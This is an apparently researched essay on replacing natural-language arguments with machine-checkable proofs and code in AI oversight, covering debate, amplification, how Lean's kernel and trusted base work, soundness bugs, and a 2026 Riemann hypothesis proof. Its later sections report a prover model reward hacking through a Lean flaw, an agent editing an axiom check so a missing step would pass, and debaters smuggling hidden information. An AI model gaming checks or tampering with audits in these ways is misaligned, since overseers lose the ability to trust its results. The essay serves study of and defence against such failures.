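# Formal proofs and executable code as substitutes for natural-language arguments in AI oversight

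## Oversight, language and the case for formal substitutes

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In most proposals, a system answers in ordinary prose, defends its answer and takes questions, and a person who could not have found the answer decides whether to accept it. These proposals assume that the system can explain itself. Some researchers expect later AI systems to be based on something other than language, and such a system might be highly capable but unable to give its reasons in words. One possible response is to ask it for output that a machine can check, either a formal proof, in which a program can verify every step, or a computer program with evidence that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do. How much of the prose now used in oversight could be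 replaced by proofs and programs depends on what the prose is for.

### Debate and amplification

An oversight protocol is a procedure by which people, or weaker systems they trust, judge the work of a more capable AI system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines this formally. One or more provers (the powerful systems) exchange messages with a verifier (the person, or a stand-in) on a fixed schedule, and the verifier then outputs either accept or reject. The definition does not require the messages to be sentences, although in most proposals they are.

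The best-known protocol is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, and only has to see which answer the last point supports. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

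They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one system supplies evidence x and H checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class known as NP. If an opponent may reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers harder questions. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

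Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number and how many lie in each half of the range. The two smaller counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore oversee a count it could not do itself, using only some addition and one primality test.

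Human judges are less dependable than H. In the experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%, which still left them wrong in more than four cases out of ten. When debate is used for training, a few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which debaters would make d mistakes before learning the right answers if the judge were perfect, but must make on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts.

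Amplification gives the person helpers instead of opponents. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person H faces a question too hard to answer alone. H breaks it into subquestions, several copies of the current system X answer them, and H combines the answers. Developers then train X to imitate the answers of this composite, written Amplify^H(X), and the improved X helps with the next round. The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Each question splits further, down to items such as average speeds or the cost of disruption during construction. Weighing the answers requires value judgments, and Christiano and colleagues hope X will learn these too.

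Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five symbolic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network and applying a permutation many times. A hard-coded algorithm took the person's place. X learned from tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues concede that these results provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks. The tasks also involved no natural language, which the transit planner's questions depend on throughout.

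### Four jobs for language

People use language for at least four purposes in these protocols, and it helps to consider them separately because a formal substitute might serve one well and another badly.

One use of natural language in oversight is to pose questions. In debate, the question can be a sentence such as "Should we interview Eve?" with a résumé attached, and the judge's instructions are also in plain language. A person can ask this question without first defining a good candidate. In amplification, the person keeps posing questions at every level of the decomposition.

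Language also conveys the arguments a judge uses to evaluate an AI's answer. Irving and colleagues show that a protocol can do this without words. Suppose AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, recommends a move in Go. A much weaker player can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the original can answer it, and the two can continue to the end of the game, when even a novice can see who has the higher score.

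"AI safety via debate" also reports a small debate experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs each claimed a different digit, one of them correctly, and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest of the image. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the programs, which had to commit to their claims in advance.

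Language also lets the overseer ask follow-up questions. In consultancy, a simpler protocol used as a baseline for debate, a single model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of a deployed model has this structure. In the experiments it reviews, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Being able to ask questions is therefore weak protection by itself, and some versions of debate have a more capable party ask them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of cross-examination in which one debater questions a copy of the other from an earlier point in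 the exchange, and the judge sees the answers. The copy has not seen the later moves, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them.

The remaining job is to volunteer information nobody asked for, as Alice does when she mentions the passport. Debate encourages such remarks because each side gains by mentioning what the other left out, and the transit example elicits them by making "search for any risks" one of the subquestions. Mathematicians do something similar when they write for each other. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) uses the word "penumbra" for what a human author tends to supply around a proof, and warns that an AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that lack it. However, the freedom to volunteer information also creates a risk. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a debater can choose among statements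 accurate enough to win in a way that conveys information about a matter the judge is not assessing.

In the Go example, the rules and the board define the question, and the argument consists of moves. The only possible follow-up is another move, so neither copy can introduce anything from outside the game.

### Three systems that might not explain themselves

From here on, "successor system" means an AI system from a later paradigm that is capable but cannot explain itself in fluent natural language. Three candidates differ considerably in what they would give an overseer.

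A game-playing search system like AlphaZero outputs a move. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gives an idea of how such a system chooses, because it used a plain form of the same technique, Monte Carlo tree search. For each turn, the program tried 10,000 continuations, scored the position at the end of each, and chose the move it had visited most often. An overseer who wanted reasons could have the move, the visit counts and the scored positions. A successor to AlphaZero would apply the same procedure to more consequential problems than Go.

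A planner with a learned world model outputs actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun left Meta to pursue his research program on such planners at his startup, AMI. Its central design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network that turns an observation into a compact list of numbers and learns to predict the list for a later observation, without reconstructing every pixel. A planner can then propose actions, predict the result of each, and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. These predictions are also lists of numbers, and the process uses no sentences at any stage.

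In 2026 this work is advancing but remains at the laboratory stage. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot data, and completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects in controlled laboratories. TuttoTech also describes H-JEPA, an October 2026 paper that LeCun co-authored, which stacks several such predictors so that the upper level's forecasts become subgoals for the level below. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), from the same month, reports a JEPA that succeeded on 89.7% of contact-rich tasks, against 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, but on only 46.2% of long-horizon tasks. AMI has announced no product or timetable, and its co-founder Michael Rabbat describes the company as still researching and building, in remarks that Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*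 relays from TechCrunch.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a form of program synthesis among its routes to guaranteed safety. Researchers would distill part of what a machine-learning system knows into formally verified code. The report compares the system to a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered but not the image processing by which she recognizes her mother. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover the algorithms, and people would deploy them as ordinary code with a proof attached.

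Researchers dispute whether any such paradigm will arrive. On 16 September 2026, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) presents the speech as a direct reply to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants to slow the development of frontier models for fear of losing control of them. Today's strongest systems are fluent and can also produce formal output alongside their prose. *ProofStudio* (2026) notes that OpenAI has released a large collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them with machine-checkable versions. An overseer of such a system can compare its prose with its formal output. Developers could attach a language model to a planner that has no language, but the explanation would then come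 from a component that did not choose the action.

### The argument for substitution

Suppose the overseer disregards any attached explanation and has only a formal channel, an output route that carries only machine-checkable artifacts. Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case that this could be enough. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs whether or not the system is aligned with human interests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build a more general framework on the same idea, and note that its guarantee would hold even for a system whose inner workings nobody can interpret. *FormalJudge* (2026) extends the approach to language models, proposing to oversee AI agents with logic solvers, partly because an agent cannot persuade a solver. None of these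 guarantees depends on the system explaining itself, so the reasoning seems to apply even to one that cannot.

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A checker, meaning a program that accepts or rejects an artifact by fixed rules, can settle whether an argument is valid without a person reading it.
2. A system without language can produce artifacts that a checker can assess.
3. The statement that the checker accepts says what the overseer wanted to know.
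4. The assumptions behind that statement hold in the world.
5. People can express what matters about the system's intent, and about their own goals, as statements of this kind.

If all five are true, people could oversee a successor system through a formal channel alone.

Premise 1 is easiest to see in a small case that Lechner and colleagues use. A system claims that a particular assignment of values to a long list of true-or-false variables satisfies a complicated formula. It provides the values, and the judge checks the claim by substituting them into the formula. Proof assistants such as Lean, programs in which people or machines write proofs as code, extend this kind of checking to mathematics in general. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a language model can keep producing candidate proofs, some of them wrong, and nobody has to trust it because the core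 of the proof assistant rejects the bad ones. Mathematicians have argued about such arrangements for decades. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in 1976 caused controversy because it shifted trust from human reading to machine checking.

Premise 2 concerns the system that produces the artifact, and its requirements differ for the three candidate systems. The search program's moves can already be checked against the rules of its game. The synthesizer's code is already a formal object, though a proof about that code is an additional output. The planner sends commands to a motor, and those commands would have to be connected to a claim.

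Premise 3 raises the question of whether a correct proof proves the right thing. *ProofStudio* draws the standard distinction between verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, and validation, which checks whether the statement captures the requirement. In a conversation, the overseer asks in her own words and may notice that the reply addresses something else. Somebody has to write the question as a specification when the channel is formal, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep that task, with help from AI.

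Premise 4 becomes relevant when a question concerns more than symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without a description of the environment, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people often care about outcomes, such as whether an action leads to someone being injured. They call this description a world model. It serves as a premise in a proof and should ideally be understandable to people, whereas the world model inside a JEPA planner is a trained network.

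Premise 5 covers the questions that worry safety researchers most. A system's intent is the goal or disposition that leads it to produce an output, as distinct from the properties of the output. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss requiring that a system provably never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from none, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Many uses would need only the middle of that scale, but a channel that replaced language altogether would need a formal counterpart for any concern an overseer might otherwise raise in words.

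Premises 1 and 2 together transfer one of the four jobs, carrying the argument, to proofs and programs. The other three premises concern how people pose the question. A follow-up question becomes a new statement for the system to prove. No premise covers volunteering information, so that job falls to whoever writes the specification, who would have to think of the passport before the system chose Bali.

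## How a proof checker works and what its verdict means

The case for replacing natural-language arguments with formal proofs and code starts from the claim that a program can determine whether an argument is valid without a person reading it. The main evidence for this is proof assistants such as Lean, which check an argument's validity mechanically by checking whether an expression in a programming language has the right type.

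### Propositions as types

In many programming languages, every expression has a type that limits how a programmer may use it. A function of type A → B takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B, and the language rejects a program that gives the function anything else. Lean also uses types for logic, treating a proposition as a type and a proof of that proposition as an expression of that type. An implication P → Q is then the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q.

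Suppose a prover already has h1 : P → Q and h2 : P, where the colon means "has the type". P might be "n is divisible by 4" and Q "n is even". Applying the function h1 to h2 gives the expression h1 h2, which has type Q and is therefore a proof that n is even. To check it, a program looks up h1 and finds that it expects a proof of P. It then looks up h2, finds a proof of P, and assigns the type Q to the whole expression. The program compares types without using the meaning of P or Q, and it would reject the expression if h2 were a proof that n is divisible by 3, because the types would not match.

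This proof assumes h1 and h2. The prover can remove that dependence by turning the expression into a function that takes h1 and h2 as inputs. The function has type (P → Q) → P → Q, which means that if P implies Q and P holds, then Q holds. Similarly, a proof that every number n has some property is a function that takes n and returns a proof that n has it. Long proofs combine such pieces into very large expressions, which the checker still goes through piece by piece.

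People usually build these expressions with tactics, small programs that construct parts of the expression, rather than writing them by hand. The finished expression goes to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that makes the final decision. Because the kernel repeats the type check from the beginning, a mistake in a tactic leads to a rejection and not to a false theorem. The kernel receives only a statement and an expression, so the prover's honesty doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The kernel also rejects an invalid step without an opponent to point it out, whereas the judge in a debate relies on an opponent to expose a false claim.

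### Finding a proof and checking it

To find the expression h1 h2, a prover may have to search a library of known theorems and choose which to apply, in what order and to what. Most of these choices don't lead to a proof. The kernel only has to check the choices that ended up in the finished proof.

Checking can still be slow because the kernel sometimes has to calculate whether two types that look different, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "4 = 4", are the same. A poorly constructed proof can make this calculation very long, but in practice the time is usually manageable. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers for Lean, measures how long each checker takes to check Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

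*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a much larger effort to find a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, most of which probably went into the writing.

### Certificates of unsatisfiability

Checkable evidence can also come from sources other than proof assistants. A certificate is data that lets a checker confirm a claim with less work than it took to find the answer. The list of true-or-false values in the example for premise 1 was a certificate that a formula has a solution. The opposite claim, that no values satisfy the formula, is harder to support because there is no such list to provide. A solver could try every combination and report that all of them failed, but a checker would have to repeat the whole search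 to confirm that report.

Solvers can instead output the reasoning that ruled the combinations out. Take a formula with two variables, a and b, and four conditions that must all hold:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The solver's certificate begins with the claim that a must be true. The checker tests this by setting a to false. Condition 1 then forces b to be true and condition 2 forces b to be false, which is impossible, so the checker adds a to its list of established facts. With a true, condition 3 forces b to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false, so the formula has no solution.

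A certificate for a real problem may contain millions of intermediate claims. The checker tests each one by assuming the opposite and following the forced values until it reaches a contradiction, so it never has to guess. The solver may have made many guesses, but a wrong guess can affect the verdict only through a claim it led to, and the checker tests every claim. Engineers use such certificates to show that a circuit design gives the right output for every input. They write "some input produces the wrong output" as a formula and ask a solver to show that the formula has no solution.

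A satisfying assignment is never longer than the formula it satisfies, but a certificate of unsatisfiability can be enormously longer than its formula. Nobody knows whether a better format could always keep the certificate short, which complexity theory poses as the question of whether problems in NP have short, checkable evidence for a "no" as well as for a "yes". A system could therefore be right that a formula has no solution and still be unable to supply evidence that an overseer has time to check.

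### What acceptance means

Lean's editor shows a double check mark next to a theorem once it has a proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the mark means that the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. The statement therefore follows from those definitions and axioms. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true, because rejection shows only that one particular expression does not prove it.

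The trusted base is everything that must be correct for acceptance to carry this meaning. It includes the kernel, since an error there could cause it to accept an invalid expression. It also includes the axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians merge objects they consider equivalent, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection without specifying how.

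A set of axioms is useless if it leads to a contradiction, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cites his earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. Most mathematicians would accept that condition, but it is an assumption. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the announcement of a conference talk, also notes that nobody has formalized the proof, so no proof checker has verified it.

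Definitions are also in the trusted base. If a file defines "prime" incorrectly, a theorem about primes will be a valid theorem about something else, and the kernel will accept it. The software that turns typed input into the formal statement and the software that displays the result are in the trusted base for the same reason.

Some proofs also require trusting the compiler, because Lean can save time by running a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accepting the result without checking it. Every check also relies on the operating system and the hardware, which Reservoir's *Comparator*, the documentation of a checking tool for Lean, explicitly includes in the trusted base.

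Where a conversation would require an overseer to trust the system's honesty, a proof checker requires them to trust only the trusted base. This is much easier to inspect, because people wrote it and it does not change with each new question.

### Placeholders

Lean lets a mathematician postpone steps of a long proof by using a placeholder called "sorry", which can stand in for a proof of any proposition. Even a proof consisting only of the placeholder passes the type check. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that Lean implements the placeholder as an axiom, and the kernel cannot distinguish an axiom that mathematicians consider justified from one that merely fills a gap.

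When a proof contains a placeholder for a missing step, Lean normally shows a warning but still builds the program. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs from real projects, therefore does not accept a successful build as a solution and separately checks that the placeholder is gone. The final proof can also rely on another theorem that contains a placeholder, even one several theorems back. The Lean Language Reference recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof does not rely on a placeholder.

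The command does not report a condition that an author wrote into the theorem itself, since a proof of "if A, then B" needs no axiom to assume A. It also does not reveal a shortcut in a definition, which changes what the theorem means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut of this kind.

### Provers trained to obtain acceptance

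Ordinary users of a proof assistant want a valid proof, and the checks above catch their mistakes. But when an AI system is trained to produce accepted proofs, a proof that exploits a flaw in the checker earns the same reward as a valid one. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw reward hacking, and a system can do it without intending to deceive.

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model it had trained with rewards for verified proofs, had sometimes exploited a flaw in an older version of Lean. Under certain conditions, Lean failed to report that a proof was incomplete, so the model's proofs passed even though they relied on a placeholder.

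Bodla and Yang (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They tested the DeepSeek model and two other provers on several benchmarks, including PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems for university students. In one condition, each model wrote complete proofs. In the other, a tree search divided the problem into subgoals, guided by a reward for attempts that compiled and had no visible placeholder. Bodla and Yang then listed the axioms that each compiled proof depended on.

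With 128 attempts per problem and the tree search, the DeepSeek model appeared to solve 44 problems, but 19 of the proofs depended on the placeholder, leaving 25 real solutions. Without the search, the audit removed 8 of 18 apparent solutions. The search produced more false solutions and more real ones in about the same proportion, and Bodla and Yang do not attribute the false ones to the search procedure. They found no proofs that relied on the placeholder from the two other models, or from the DeepSeek model on the other benchmarks.

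In these cases, the kernel correctly recorded that the proofs depended on an extra axiom, but the surrounding software did not report this. The problem is therefore easy to fix once somebody looks for it, but anyone who had relied on the standard checks would have overstated the model's results by three quarters.

An AI agent can also interfere with the audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how agents formalized a result from quantum complexity theory. Each time the project was built, a program compared the axioms behind the main theorems with a list of expected ones and stopped if they differed. When one of these checks failed, an agent repairing the code added the placeholder to the expected list. Another check detected the change fourteen minutes later, and the list was then restored and the missing step proved. This was the only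 such case recorded in the project, but it shows why an overseer should prevent the prover from changing the checker's settings.

### The argument that proof assistants are not adversarially robust

In January 2026, a group of proof engineers argued more generally that interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust, meaning that it does not hold up against a prover that looks for weaknesses. One reason they gave is that an AI could use an axiom that defeats the user's purpose. The axiom of choice, for example, allows a proof that an object exists without giving a method for finding it, which is little help to someone who wanted a working algorithm. Another reason is that some proof assistants let users suspend the usual checks in marked parts of a file. People may accept this from a colleague whose work they read carefully, but an AI with a tendency to reward hack deserves less trust.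 Lean also lets users extend the language with their own programs, which could change how a statement appears or what it means.

The engineers' other concern was soundness bugs, errors that let a checker accept a proof of a contradiction. One such bug is enough to prove any statement. On the public issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, they counted 9 open and 74 closed issues under the label for proofs of falsehood. The count shows that such errors are a normal part of maintaining a proof assistant, but not how many affected ordinary use or how easily a prover could have found them. The engineers did not know of any case of an AI misleading someone with an obscure proof of a contradiction, but they expected one to become more likely as the tools improved.

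By the end of July, two soundness bugs had come to light in Lean's kernel. One earlier objection had been that the kernel had no known holes and that Lean's developers could secure the rest with more effort. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second emerged after Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was produced with AI assistance and contained no placeholder. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour. They attribute the bug to an error in how the kernel handled one kind of type definition, in an account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness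 bug #14576*.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company had found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. This flaw was in a basic library function, outside the kernel, and affected every stable version of Lean up to that point.

These cases weaken premise 1 but don't refute it. If the trusted base is correct, a checker can verify that a proof is valid without a human reading it, and none of the bugs shows that a correct checker is impossible. But a capable prover searches the trusted base for errors much more thoroughly than ordinary users do, and the absence of known bugs is weaker evidence when few people have looked for them. For this reason, The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially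 malicious and recommends stricter checks for them.

### Making the checker harder to fool

Defenders of proof assistants first reply that the kernel is a much smaller target than the tools around it. The DeepSeek model and Trail of Bits both exploited code outside the kernel, and an overseer can avoid relying on much of that code when deciding whether to accept a proof.

Comparator, a tool that the Lean developers originally built for AI mathematics competitions, checks whether an AI system has proved the theorem it was given. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the AI system submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the submission's code cannot affect anything else, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the submission proves the same statement, including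 the definitions the statement uses, and that the proof depends only on permitted axioms. It then runs the proof through the kernel again. The person should not have opened the submission in Lean beforehand, because building a Lean file can run code that alters the trusted file.

According to Reservoir, the guarantee still depends on the sandbox, the kernel and the person's own statement. It is also weaker if the person leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. For example, if the person asks for an answer equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and expects "true" or "false", the prover can pass by repeating the hypothesis.

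Comparator would have protected users from the first of the July bugs, since exploiting it required running code in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), a proof could exploit the second bug even through comparator, because the invalid proof survived the export and the kernel accepted it again.

An overseer can guard against such errors by also checking proofs with a second kernel, written by different people. Comparator can also run proofs through nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, so that the overseer needs only one of the two kernels to be correct. Nanoda did not share the second July bug, so it would have rejected a proof that relied on that bug alone. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a separate nanoda bug that its developers had only just fixed. Two kernels with different errors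 protect well against accidents, since an ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger both errors. They protect less well against a prover that searches for errors, because it can look for one in each kernel and combine them, though each additional kernel makes that search harder.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests the available kernels. Breitner (2026) opened the project's discussion thread, *Lean Kernel Arena*, in January, and one of the first topics was an invalid test proof that nanoda had accepted. The Arena now runs 36 checkers, written in languages ranging from Rust to COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs, many of which target specific possible kernel errors. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97, while nine other checkers accept at least one. A checker that passes has avoided the mistakes somebody thought to test for, but Carneiro points out that soundness bugs generally occur where the developer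 did not consider that an error was possible, so tests tend to miss them.

Carneiro's own approach is to prove that a checker is correct. Lean4Lean is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the kernel's code. In a later version of the paper, Carneiro reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, and the work uncovered one soundness bug. Lean4Lean is less useful as an independent check on the official kernel. Its code derives directly from that kernel and probably shares some of its errors, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"*.

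Even a complete proof that Lean's kernel is correct would require some trust. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a proof that the kernel never accepts a contradiction needs assumptions beyond Lean's logic. The proof also has to be checked. If Lean's own kernel checks it, a bug in the kernel could hide the error that the proof is supposed to rule out, although an independent kernel could check the proof as well.

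## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026, accepted before it was understood

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it in full. They relied on Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, so the case tests premise 1, that a checker can settle whether an argument is valid without a person reading it.

### The release

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every input at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. If true, the hypothesis limits the error of a standard formula for counting primes, even for numbers too large to check by counting. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives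 the example of the first trillion whole numbers, among which the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had found a proof. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no conventional paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the length as 17,374,215 lines.

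The note only outlines the mathematics. It starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones, so if each of N points is a zero repeated m times, N is at most d/m. Stepanov constructed polynomials with many repeated zeros to limit the number of points on a curve. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one through a long chain of "theta lifts", transformations that carry functions associated with one group of symmetries to functions associated with another.

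Alpöge acknowledged he had not mastered large parts of the argument. He drew on a machine-written summary to describe Claude's contribution and warned that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt.

### What the checkers established

The Lean and Mathlib communities finished enough of their review in a day to issue a joint statement, although Hindustan Times had predicted that a review could take weeks. Mint (2026) quotes the statement as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

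Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks, and other volunteers ran their own. All the files compiled without errors, a text search found no placeholders, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The build's Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which ruled out a hidden change to Mathlib's definitions.

To guard against malicious code, volunteers rebuilt the archive in a sandbox and got an identical proof export, which is an inert data file. Lean's kernel had already accepted every file, and four other checkers (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) now accepted the export or its modules. According to Mint, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

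Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. Nanoda checked the proof in under 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, according to HeadTopics. Lean4lean reached a limit on calculation steps in five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Some checks took longer. On 22 November, Lean's default kernel was still checking the full export, and the official Comparator run had not finished its kernel stages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, had said he was waiting for that run. Shorter versions of the proof passed Comparator within days, so confidence in the result no longer depends on the official run.

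The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Kumar showed in July that one proof could exploit separate bugs in two kernels, so this is possible in principle. Here, though, a false proof would have had to get past at least five checkers, two of them with correctness proofs of their own. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero. Most mathematicians had also expected the hypothesis to be true, which made the result easier to believe. But it also gave people less reason to suspect a bug than a surprising result would have, so the independent checkers matter more.

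Another claimed proof shows how much time the checkers saved. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it after the Lean community had certified Alpöge's 17 million lines. The comparison is not entirely fair because Masullo had not finished writing, but his readers have to judge each step, which nobody had to do for the Lean proof.

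### What people still had to read

The kernels could not check whether the theorem in the archive stated the Riemann hypothesis. People had done most of the work on that question before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which appeared 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics also used Mathlib's statement, with a placeholder where the proof would go.

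In words, the Mathlib definition is that if zeta(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The usual wording does not exclude 1, because the zeta function has no value there. Functions in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns zeta an arbitrary value at 1. A reader who knows this can see that the exclusion is harmless, but a kernel cannot check this.

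After the release, two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and community members reread the definitions by hand. The proof also passed a less direct test, in which volunteers combined it with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality. Robin's inequality is the claim that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians already knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The result passed a full Comparator run, which is useful evidence because people can check the formal version of Robin's inequality without knowing anything about the zeta function.

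The archive's other four main theorems cover Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge called this result the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians often use for a claim about much broader families. The theorems do not cover those families, as Maier points out, so anyone relying on the name alone would overestimate what the checkers confirmed.

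A later result required more human judgment. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three outside results as axioms. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, someone still has to establish that these axioms match the published theorems they represent.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

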